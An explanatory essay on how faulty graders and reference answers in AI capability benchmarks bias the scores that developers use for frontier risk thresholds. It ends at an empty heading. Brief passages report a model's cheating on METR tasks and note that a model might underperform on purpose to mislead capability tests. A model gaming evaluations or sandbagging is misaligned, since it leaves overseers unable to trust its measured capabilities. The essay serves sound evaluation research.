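# Checking AI capability benchmarks for error before using them in risk decisions

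## What is a capability benchmark, and how does its score enter a decision about risk?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. A task may be a single exam question or a job with many steps, such as repairing a program or breaking into a practice computer. Researchers built benchmarks to compare models and track progress in the field. Companies developing the most advanced models now also use benchmarks to judge whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and so what protections it needs before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a policy for managing such risks.

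The grader is the part of a benchmark that decides whether a model solved a task. It can be an answer key, a set of software tests, a second model acting as judge, or a person. Many graders rely on a reference answer, the solution that the benchmark treats as correct. A model's score usually means its pass rate, which is the share of tasks that the grader marks as solved. The pass rate depends on how many attempts count. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts a hacking challenge as passed if the model solves it in any of ten attempts, because a real attacker can also try again. Averaging over single attempts gives a lower figure for the same model.

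For longer tests, testers usually run the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts so that it can open files, run commands and react to the results.

### How SWE-bench makes a task out of a bug fix

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair that OpenAI has used in judging risk, draws its material from programmers' everyday work on GitHub, a website that hosts code. Someone who finds a bug in a program there, or wants a new feature, writes an issue describing it. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to the code. Careful programmers also include tests, which are short programs that run the changed code and check what it does. If the project's maintainers approve, they merge the changes.

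Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's test files. Then they ran the new tests on the code before and after the fix. They kept a candidate if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it, and if everything installed and ran without errors. That left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

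For each task, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, typically thousands of files. It does not receive the tests or the original programmer's fix, which is the reference answer and is called the gold patch. The average gold patch changes 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000, so a large part of the work is finding the right place to make the change.

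The grader applies the model's changes to the code and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the original fix and passed after it, show whether the model fixed the problem. The pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after, show whether the model broke something else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit.

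OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example of a well-specified task. A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that the function kernS crashed when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The fail-to-pass test runs kernS on the same expression and checks that it returns the correct result. Anyone who reads the issue can tell what the test will check, and any correct fix will pass.

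Building tasks this way takes little work, since nobody has to write a problem or a marking scheme. But the programmers wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, and didn't need them to be fair to someone who had read only the issue and solved the problem another way.

The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By August 2024 the top systems solved 20%, and part of the gain came from scaffolds. OpenAI noted that on a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold that retrieved files for it to read and 28.3% with a more elaborate one. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and changing only the scaffold can change the score tenfold.

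### How a score reaches a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. If a measured indicator of risk reaches a certain level, the developer must provide a matching level of protection. Stelling and colleagues argue that developers should commit in advance to pausing if they cannot provide it.

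Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) graded each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories of risk. One category, Model Autonomy, concerned a model's ability to act on its own, which it would need to copy itself out of a company's computers, gather resources or improve itself. A model reached Medium if it could reliably carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for instance by completing a paid freelance job. It also reached Medium if, with basic scaffolding, it could carry out well-specified coding tasks in a small or self-contained codebase. Medium, assessed with safeguards in place, was the highest grade at which OpenAI would release a model.

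In August 2024 OpenAI described SWE-bench as one of several evaluations it used to track the Medium level of Model Autonomy. SWE-bench clearly fits the coding half of that level's definition, and its real repositories are harder to work with than toy ones. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, its main model at the time, Low on autonomy after testing it on tasks such as setting up an open-source language model on a rented cloud server.

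The grade rose in January 2025 with o3-mini, a smaller model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI (2025) tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that software developers had screened for unsound tasks. The model solved 61% of the tasks with OpenAI's own scaffold and 39% with a public one called Agentless, though the two runs used slightly different versions of o3-mini. OpenAI wrote that performance on this benchmark "elevates it to Medium", and o3-mini became the company's first model at that level of autonomy. OpenAI's staff matched test results to likely risk levels, and an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviewed the evidence and set the level, so the grade did not follow automatically from any score.

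Three months later, OpenAI rewrote the policy as version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It dropped the Low and Medium grades, explaining that they had played no operational part, so the level that SWE-bench helped to track in 2024 no longer exists. OpenAI also split up Model Autonomy. The ability to speed up AI research became its own category, AI Self-improvement, while long unsupervised action and self-replication moved to a list of subjects for further study. The remaining thresholds are High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical creates an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

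Version 2 also describes how a score leads to a decision. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a report. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper study through outside experts or laboratory trials. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision. The group is supposed to consider how robust the tests are as well as what they show. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, however, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further.

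OpenAI promised a further revision of the policy in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after its agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face and a forthcoming model showed early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Such policies now have some legal force. Developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to submit one, and California requires large developers to publish theirs. Stelling and colleagues note that the California law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own policy, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for these two sets of rules and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

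### Which abilities developers test

Three areas account for most of the testing. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so developers test skills such a person would need. For one benchmark, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures they had used themselves, planted mistakes in them, and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve experts took the test, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the Astra model, released in September 2026, scored 48.4%.

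In cybersecurity, the concern is that a model could find and exploit weaknesses in well-defended systems by itself. Many tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Others start from publicly known flaws. In ExploitBench, for example, the model must turn each of 41 such flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack.

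Tests of autonomy and AI research include SWE-bench and MLE-bench, a collection of 75 data-science competitions in which a model designs and trains other models. In this area, OpenAI's High threshold is an effect on research equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. No pass rate translates directly into that effect, so people have to decide what score on a stand-in task would be worrying. OpenAI says this choice was difficult for several of its newer biology tests, and that it surveyed 14 outside experts for help.

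### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A developer rules out a danger by arguing that the model fails the tests and so lacks the ability. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Ruling a danger in means arguing that the model passes and so has the ability.

Meta took the first approach with Code World Model, a programming model, when it released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Meta compared it with three capable models that were already freely available. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, Code World Model solved 10 and the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk from models already in circulation, which is a narrower claim than saying the model is harmless.

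Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks a capability only to the extent that a capable model would have passed. Meta gave the models two basic tools and did not retrain them to remove their safety training, and it acknowledged that richer tools might have revealed more. Testers' efforts to get a model's best performance are called elicitation, and OpenAI treats any single round of it as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI kept o3-mini below High on autonomy because it did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research. On one of these, reproducing code changes by the company's own engineers, it scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that the model had failed because of the format, since it kept calling a tool that did not exist, so the score is weak evidence about its research ability.

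Sometimes a developer cannot determine whether a model has a dangerous capability. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Because of this doubt, it tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the danger was present. That conclusion depends on the model's successes being genuine. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI did not base its conclusion on that score because it worried that the model had seen the benchmark's old flaws in training. Its experts had also gathered much stronger evidence by testing Astra on a real, hardened browser, where the model found unknown flaws and combined them into a working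 attack that ran commands on the underlying computer.

In August 2024, OpenAI explained why it examines the tests themselves. Its staff had found SWE-bench tasks that looked hard or even impossible to solve as written, so the benchmark's scores systematically understated what models could do. OpenAI wrote that work on catastrophic risk must therefore include examining the evaluations, to reduce the chance of "underestimating or overestimating performance in important risk categories". An underestimate undermines the argument from failure, which a company relies on when it wants to release a model without further safeguards. An overestimate can lead the company to restrict or delay a model over an ability the model does not have.

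## How can a faulty benchmark lead to the wrong decision?

A grader can mark a correct solution wrong (a false reject) or mark a wrong or empty solution right (a false accept). The combined effect of these errors on a score depends on how often each happens and how good the model is, so the same benchmark can score one model too high and another too low.

### The arithmetic of a biased score

Let p be the share of tasks that a model truly solves. Let a be the false-reject rate, meaning the share of correct solutions that the grader marks wrong, and let b be the false-accept rate, the share of failed attempts that it marks right. The observed score q adds the genuine successes that the grader accepts to the failures that it lets through:

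q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Subtracting the true rate p leaves the bias:

q − p = b(1 − p) − ap

False accepts raise the score and false rejects lower it, but false accepts can only occur on tasks the model failed, and false rejects only on tasks it solved. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives the same expression for automatic scorers of chatbot answers. Crayton traces its general form to epidemiology, where researchers have studied since the 1950s how an imperfect diagnostic test distorts comparisons between groups.

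Suppose that a benchmark has a false-reject rate of 30% and a false-accept rate of 5%.

| True success rate | Observed score | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | +5 |
| 10% | 11.5% | +1.5 |
| 14.3% | 14.3% | 0 |
| 60% | 44% | −16 |
| 80% | 57% | −23 |
| 100% | 70% | −30 |

The grader rejects 30% of correct solutions (a = 0.30), so even a perfect model scores only 1 − a, or 70%. The grader also accepts 5% of incorrect solutions (b = 0.05). Together, these errors shrink any real improvement by a factor of 1 − a − b, or 0.65, so a model that improves by 10 points gains only 6.5 points on the benchmark.

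False accepts, b(1 − p), and false rejects, ap, cancel when the model's true success rate p is b/(a + b), which is 14.3% here. Below that rate the benchmark overstates ability, because the grader has many failures to accept by mistake and few successes to reject. As models improve past it, that balance shifts and the benchmark starts to understate ability. A benchmark can therefore seem accurate, or even slightly generous, when it is new and then badly understate later models, even if no task has changed. When Claude 2 solved 1.96% of SWE-bench, a false-reject rate of 30% would have lowered its score by less than one percentage point.

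Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards to any model that solves 60% of these tasks. The model that truly solves 80% scores only 57%, so it doesn't get them. A model would have to solve about 85% to score 60%, so any model that solves between 60% and 85% would go without the safeguards it should have. If the developer had set the threshold at 75%, no model could have reached it by solving tasks correctly.

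One remedy is to move the threshold. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study how to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit when another language model does the grading. They convert the limit using the grader's error rates, estimated from a small set of human labels, and then tighten it because those estimates are uncertain. In the notation used here, a threshold T on the true rate becomes b + (1 − a − b)T on the observed score, so the 60% threshold becomes 44%.

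The formula treats a and b as constants, but they vary with the difficulty of the tasks. Benchmark builders often keep only the examples that current models get wrong, which can include examples with a mistaken answer key, because a correct answer to those is marked wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice. About 11% of the labels were wrong overall, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 tested classifiers missed. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. False rejects therefore tend to be more common in tests built to be hard, which are the ones developers need for their strongest models.

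Filtering doesn't always have this result. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier missed, but people then picked out the clear ones, and Guo found that about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. The number of faults also doesn't determine the size of the bias. Guo could check part of ImageNet-Hard, another filtered set, against the relabelling. In that part, 32% of the images had no correct label among the accepted answers, yet rescoring with corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about one point. A faulty task doesn't lower a model's score if the model would have failed it anyway, and false accepts can offset false rejects.

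### What each error costs

A score that is too low can leave a dangerous model without safeguards, while one that is too high can hold back a harmless model and take up safety researchers' time on a threat the model does not pose. Feng and colleagues give priority to limiting the first error. They first fix the chance of certifying an unsafe model, at 5% in their main illustration, and then accept whatever rate of needless rejection follows from the data.

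If missing a dangerous ability does 100 times as much harm as adding safeguards needlessly, safeguards are worth adding whenever the probability that the model has the ability exceeds about 1%. If it does ten times as much harm, the cutoff is about 9%. The harms that OpenAI's thresholds cover are large enough to suggest a high ratio, though the expected harm from a miss also depends on how likely someone is to misuse the ability. A miss can also be harder to undo, because a developer can lift a restriction after a better test but can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

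Restricting a model needlessly still does harm. A model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who repair them, and pausing one, as OpenAI did with some of its internal work on Astra, keeps researchers from using it while the doubt lasts. If the only aim were to avoid missing a dangerous model, a developer could treat every model as dangerous and would not need a benchmark.

Low scores can also misdirect research. On the benchmark in the example, a model that scores 68% already solves about 97% of the tasks. Most of the 32-point gap to a perfect score comes from errors in the grader, so engineers who try to close it are mostly trying to satisfy broken tests.

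### Rankings can survive errors that ruin a threshold

If the error rates are the same for two models, the gap between their observed scores is (1 − a − b) times the true gap. As long as a and b add up to less than one, the better model still scores higher on average. In the example, models that truly solve 80% and 60% score 57% and 44%. They are ranked correctly, but both fall below the 60% line they should have reached. Checking only whether the ranking looks sensible would not reveal this error.

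One real example is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded models' answers to its physics questions, dropping flawed questions and correcting the marking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.28% to 78.66%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 47.03% to 75.65%. The models stayed in the same order, but both scores rose by about 30 points, enough to cross any threshold between 50% and 75%. The gap between them also widened, from a quarter of a point to three points.

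A broader revision of the same exam changed scores less. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked and repaired questions across the exam's subjects, and eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average. On the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. Even the smaller overall gain would move a model from just below a risk threshold to above it.

Older benchmarks followed a similar pattern. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how the ranking of image classifiers carries over from one dataset to another with surprising regularity, while their accuracies do not, even when the datasets are similar. It concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. A ranking may be all that a researcher needs to choose which model to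 build on, but a capability threshold relies on the accuracy itself, which doesn't carry over.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a theorem that seems to justify using noisy labels in a benchmark. It considers two classifiers that answer a yes-or-no question about each example, and a fixed budget for paying people to supply the correct answers. The budget might buy one label for each of 3,000 examples, or three labels for each of 1,000, with a majority vote to settle disagreements. Benchmark builders commonly choose the majority vote, but the paper shows that, for a large enough budget, single labels give a better chance of identifying the better classifier.

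If each label is correct with probability r, the expected gap between the classifiers shrinks to 2r − 1 times its true size. (This is the factor 1 − a − b again, with both error rates equal to 1 − r.) A vote among three people makes the labels more accurate and widens the observed gap, but by a factor of 1.5 at most. Tripling the number of examples helps more, because it reduces the random error in the gap by a factor of √3, about 1.73. This comparison gives the intuition, but the full proof relies on Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly unlikely averages become rarer as a sample grows.

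Suppose we want to know whether one classifier has reached 80% accuracy. Its true accuracy is 90%, and each label is correct 80% of the time. On the larger test, with one label per example, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, because a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question matches a wrong label. On the smaller test, which uses the majority of three labels, the labels are right 89.6% of the time and the expected score is about 82%. Both scores are below the true accuracy, but the smaller test usually places the classifier above 80%, which is correct. The larger test places it below 80%, and adding examples only makes that wrong result look more certain, because they reduce random error but not the bias.

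Dorner and Hardt exempt cases where a classifier's precise error rate matters more than the ranking, and cases where unlabelled examples are expensive. Risk thresholds fall under the first exemption. Long tasks for agents fall under the second, because skilled people need time to build them. Dorner and Hardt's model also assumes that labellers make independent mistakes, which a vote can correct. But a software test that wrongly accepts only one particular fix will reject the same valid alternative every time it runs.

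Even the ranking can be wrong if errors affect one side of the comparison more than the other. In Crayton, six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer counted how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. The scorer looked accurate overall, with an F1 score of 0.916, where 1 is perfect. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, although the samples were small enough that chance could explain the spread. By the scorer's count, a prompt expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one on 300 matched cases. With a second language model as the reference, the increase was 2.3 points, which is compatible with no effect.

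Label errors can also reverse the ranking of two models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) reports that, on ImageNet with corrected labels, the small classifier ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rises by just 6%. The Max Planck essay warns that the stability of older rankings does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, where adding a few weak models can reorder the leaders.

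### High thresholds leave almost no room for faults

The nonprofit research group METR measures AI models mainly by their 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Many jobs need far greater reliability, and readers have asked for a 99% horizon. In January 2026, a METR researcher explained that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and label noise far below 1%. If faults in the benchmark capped scores at 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

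If a benchmark has a false-reject rate of 2% and no false accepts, a perfect model scores 98%, so no model can show 99% reliability. At a rate of 1%, only a perfect model can. To score 99% on 300 tasks, a model can fail at most three, and a single broken task uses up one of those failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason for not reporting results at 99% reliability.

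Even a model's 50% time horizon is hard to estimate precisely. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. According to the January post, the error bars on comparisons between models are somewhat smaller, because models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks. The uncertainty also grows as models approach the limit of what the task suite can measure. When METR recalculated its results in March 2026 without the publicly available tasks, most models' estimates moved by 5% to 10%, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time, fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few AI research problems.

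A false reject on an easy task always lowers a model's pass rate, but it can raise the model's time horizon. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures across tasks of different lengths. Failures on very short tasks flatten the curve and push its midpoint towards longer tasks. In the March analysis, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The bias formula applies to the raw score, so a developer whose threshold uses a fitted figure has to work out how each fault changes the fitted result.

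### Can safety margins and other evidence absorb the error?

A developer might answer that this matters little in practice, because it can set its alarm threshold well below the level it fears and never relies on one score alone. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, supports this reply. METR put the model's 50% horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, a more than fourfold range. It still concluded that, if trends held, further development over the next six months would pose little risk of the model automating AI research or copying itself beyond human control. That conclusion allowed for aggressive growth in the horizon, and the measurement agreed with past trends, other benchmarks, tasks scored by hand, and METR's own impressions of the model. An error of a factor of two doesn't change the decision when the dangerous level is far away, although METR could not rule out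 a sharp break from the trend.

Benchmark errors matter more as models come closer to a threshold. In the worked example, a developer needs a margin of 16 points to catch every model whose true rate is 60% or higher. Even with a margin of 10 points, which puts the alarm at 50%, it would miss models whose true rate is between 60% and 69%. The right margin depends on the grader's error rates, a and b, so a developer cannot choose one sensibly without estimating them.

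Some errors are also too large for any practical margin to cover. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and classed its behaviour on some tasks as cheating. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

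Additional evidence helps to the extent that its errors are independent. If two tests each miss a dangerous ability one time in five, for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in 25. If a shared fault causes both misses, such as a grader that rejects the same valid solutions in each test, the second test adds nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives a related rule of thumb for tests in which an agent deals with a simulated user and an automatic judge scores the result. The rule multiplies the shares of the valid signal that the tasks, the simulation and the judging each retain. In an illustrative case where those shares are 70%, 80% and 75%, the whole test retains at most 42%, and biases shared between the stages can make the true figure lower.

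The timing of the additional evidence matters more, I would argue, than its amount.

 

Under OpenAI's framework, a falsely low benchmark score can end the inquiry before anyone gathers the evidence that was supposed to correct it, whereas a falsely high score can lead to a closer review by experts, who may discover the mistake.

A developer can avoid depending on benchmark results by choosing safeguards that work whatever the model's abilities are. A safety case discussed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes this approach because a model might underperform on purpose, which would leave an error of unknown size in every measurement of its capability. This approach also protects against a faulty benchmark, but the developer must then apply the safeguards to every model, including those that don't need them.

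## What makes a benchmark score a model too low?

A grader usually rejects correct work because it checks for something the instructions left out, or because something outside the model's control breaks. Builders can easily miss these faults because they usually check a task by confirming that the reference solution passes, as SWE-bench's builders did for every task. Other correct solutions may still fail.

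### Tests that accept only one solution

The SWE-bench task scikit-learn-14520 comes from a user's report about scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The user had noticed that a setting called "copy" had no effect in a tool that turns documents into tables of numbers, and asked if they were missing something. A programmer who read the report might reasonably make the setting work or remove it. The project's programmers decided instead to keep it for a while and warn people that it would be removed. The test therefore requires a warning, in their exact words, that the setting is unused, has been deprecated since version 0.22 and will be removed in version 0.24. The report doesn't mention a warning, and the model can't see the discussion in which the programmers settled the wording. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible.

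In another task, pylint-4551, a model can fail because it didn't guess the name of a function. Pylint is a program that checks Python code, and it includes a tool that draws diagrams of how a program is organised. A user wanted the diagrams to show what type of value each item holds, such as text, when the programmer had noted it in the code. The programmer who added this feature wrote a helper function called get_annotation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the test file starts by loading a function of that name, which the task description never gives. If a model calls its function something else, Python can't load the test file, and the tests fail without checking any diagrams.

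Sometimes the required detail is a single value. Django, a toolkit for building websites, has a date form that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that the test for this bug requires the form to return the text "0-0-0", although the bug report doesn't specify what to return. A programmer could stop the crash by returning whatever the visitor typed, as the form already does with other invalid dates, but that solution fails the test.

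Tests can also check whole features that the description omits. The task sympy-18199 concerns a function that finds whole numbers that leave a given remainder when raised to a given power and divided by another number. In the description, the only issue is that the function misses the solution zero when the remainder is zero. But the original pull request fixed three issues with the function, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so these attempts counted as failures.

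Among the hard tasks that OpenAI audited for that article, 35.5% had tests that enforced unstated details and 18.8% had tests of unstated features. OpenAI first called the second kind "wide tests", but put them under "underspecified prompts" in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its July 2026 audit of the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Either name fits, because the fault is a mismatch between the description and the tests. Adding a few sentences to the sympy description would make its tests fair.

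### Instructions with more than one reasonable reading

OSWorld tests whether an agent can use a desktop computer, for example to edit a document or search a website. When the agent finishes, the grader usually compares the state of the machine with a target state. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the group that built the benchmark, lists many instructions that allowed more than one correct result. One task asks the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. A blank line separates them, and the agent can reasonably double-space that line or leave it alone. Another task asks the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth is unavailable, so it isn't clear whether the agent should report success or say that the task is impossible.

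OSWorld includes some tasks that are meant to be impossible, which an agent passes by saying they can't be done. XLANG Lab found that agents could do some of them. One task was to change the background of a code editor. The editor has no adequate built-in option for this, but an agent can install an extension that does it. The benchmark's builders hadn't thought of that, so an agent that changed the background would be marked as failing.

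Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the same benchmark and found a task about renting a car at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of the next month. The grader also requires noon as the time on both dates, which the instruction doesn't mention. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same fault in BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries. One question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one valid query returns all of them and another returns only one. The grader compares the output with that of a single reference query, so it marks one of the two valid queries wrong.

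Some tasks lack information that the model needs. One problem in Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems, asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" but doesn't include the figure. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5's reply pointed out the omission and requested the diagram, and that the language model acting as judge marked this wrong. For 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with an image, GPT-5 replied that information needed to solve them was missing. The researchers confirmed that these replies were correct, but one judging model marked all 28 wrong and another marked 27 wrong. A model that guesses has at least some chance of matching the answer key, so the grading favours guessing over pointing out that information is missing.

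### Wrong reference answers

SWE-Bench Pro contains a task from Flipt, a program that companies use to switch features on for some users and not others. Flipt's rules include "is one of" and "is not one of", which check whether a value appears in a list. One test checks the value 3 against the list 5, 3.14159, 4. Since 3 isn't in the list, "is not one of" should be true, but the test expects false. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the original programmer mistakenly made the two rules behave identically. The project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark had copied the earlier test, so a model has to reproduce the bug to pass. Running the reference solution wouldn't reveal the problem, because it has the same bug.

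In a simpler case, an OSWorld task involves calculating a price from a table. The stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27.

A reference answer can also be true but incomplete, which lowers a strong model's score more than a weak one's. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key lists (2, 1), (3, 1) and the same pairs reversed, but (9, 2) also works, because 17 divides 85. A model that gave only the four listed pairs would have received the point. GPT-5 instead gave a general condition that covers every valid pair. Ballon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini, which was judging the answers and had been told to treat the key as correct, marked GPT-5's complete answer wrong.

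### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Many maths graders have to find the final answer in a model's reply before they can check it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public leaderboard with 1,324 difficult maths problems. The prompt included five worked examples, and models had to end their replies in the same way, with "Final answer is [answer]. I hope it is correct." Replies that instead ended with the correct number in a box, a common way to mark a final answer, usually scored nothing. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows that correct answers in the required format could fail too. The grader read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as the answer 0 and did not accept 0.333333 for 1/3.

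Hugging Face replaced the grader and re-marked all 3,751 submitted models. Scores rose by 4.66 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores because they usually put their answers in boxes, which the old grader did not read correctly. The top 20 in maths also changed substantially.

Zhu and colleagues cite a similar figure, an underestimate of 5.3% caused by graders' unstated assumptions about the form of an answer. The figure probably comes from Hugging Face's documentation for its new grader, *Math-Verify*, which gives a score of 13.28% where an older grader gives 8.02%. The difference is 5.3 percentage points, so if the new grader is right, the old one missed about 40% of the correct answers.

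It's debatable whether a model that ignores a required format deserves the point. Zhu and colleagues count it as a real failure if the task states the format, and the leaderboard's worked examples did show the phrase. Hugging Face saw a problem with marking correct answers wrong for their format when the aim is to measure a model's maths ability. I think Hugging Face's argument is stronger for risk decisions, because someone who wants dangerous information from a model can read it in any format.

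A language model judge removes the need for a fixed phrase, but it must still recognise equivalent answers. For one Omni-MATH problem, the answer key gives a long sum, and GPT-5 answered with the short formula n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. For n = 4 both give 7, and two mathematicians, with help from several language models, confirmed that they always agree. Omni-Judge, the benchmark's own judging model, marked the formula wrong. Ballon and colleagues also found problems that cannot be graded properly by comparing final answers. In one, GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's rules, but the judge marked it wrong because it differed from the exact value.

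### Environments that fail or change

A correct solution can also fail because of the computer the test runs on. OpenAI found that some SWE-bench tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version. One OSWorld task is to paste a picture at the cursor in a document. A set-up script first moves the cursor to the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor is still loading, the agent starts from the wrong place. On some cloud machines, the word processor took a minute to open the first time. XLANG Lab noted that agents' scores depended partly on how fast the tester's computer was.

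Tasks on live websites add faults that benchmark builders can't prevent. Shops and search engines block visitors that look automated, or ask them to prove they are human. One task required downloading a results file from an internet speed test, but the site later removed that option.

A website redesign can make a grader mark a task as failed even if the agent did everything right. Many OSWorld graders find information by its exact position or label in a page's code, which a redesign can change. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the section that uses the Chrome browser. They estimated that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in that section.

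But 13 of 46 tasks is 28%, so the agent could have lost 28 points only if it would otherwise have passed every broken task. That seems unlikely, since XLANG Lab later measured a version of UI-TARS at 40% on the whole repaired benchmark. I would treat 28 points as the upper limit on how much these faults lowered its score.

Decay of this kind makes an unchanged model appear to get worse, and repairs can make it appear to improve. Epoch AI found that about 10% of the tasks in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* rely on live data, and that the builders had changed about 10% of the instructions since a major revision in July 2025. Testers may also run different sets of tasks. The builders say on the OSWorld website that testers may leave out eight Google Drive tasks that can fail during set-up, so a full run may have 369 or 361 tasks.

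Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark is released. This makes scores comparable, but the agent then works on copies of websites, which may lack the obstacles found on real ones. Without freezing or a similar step, careful checking before release isn't enough. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release in April 2024, but the following year about ten people still needed roughly two months to deal with some 300 reported problems.

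### Why broken tasks gather among the hardest

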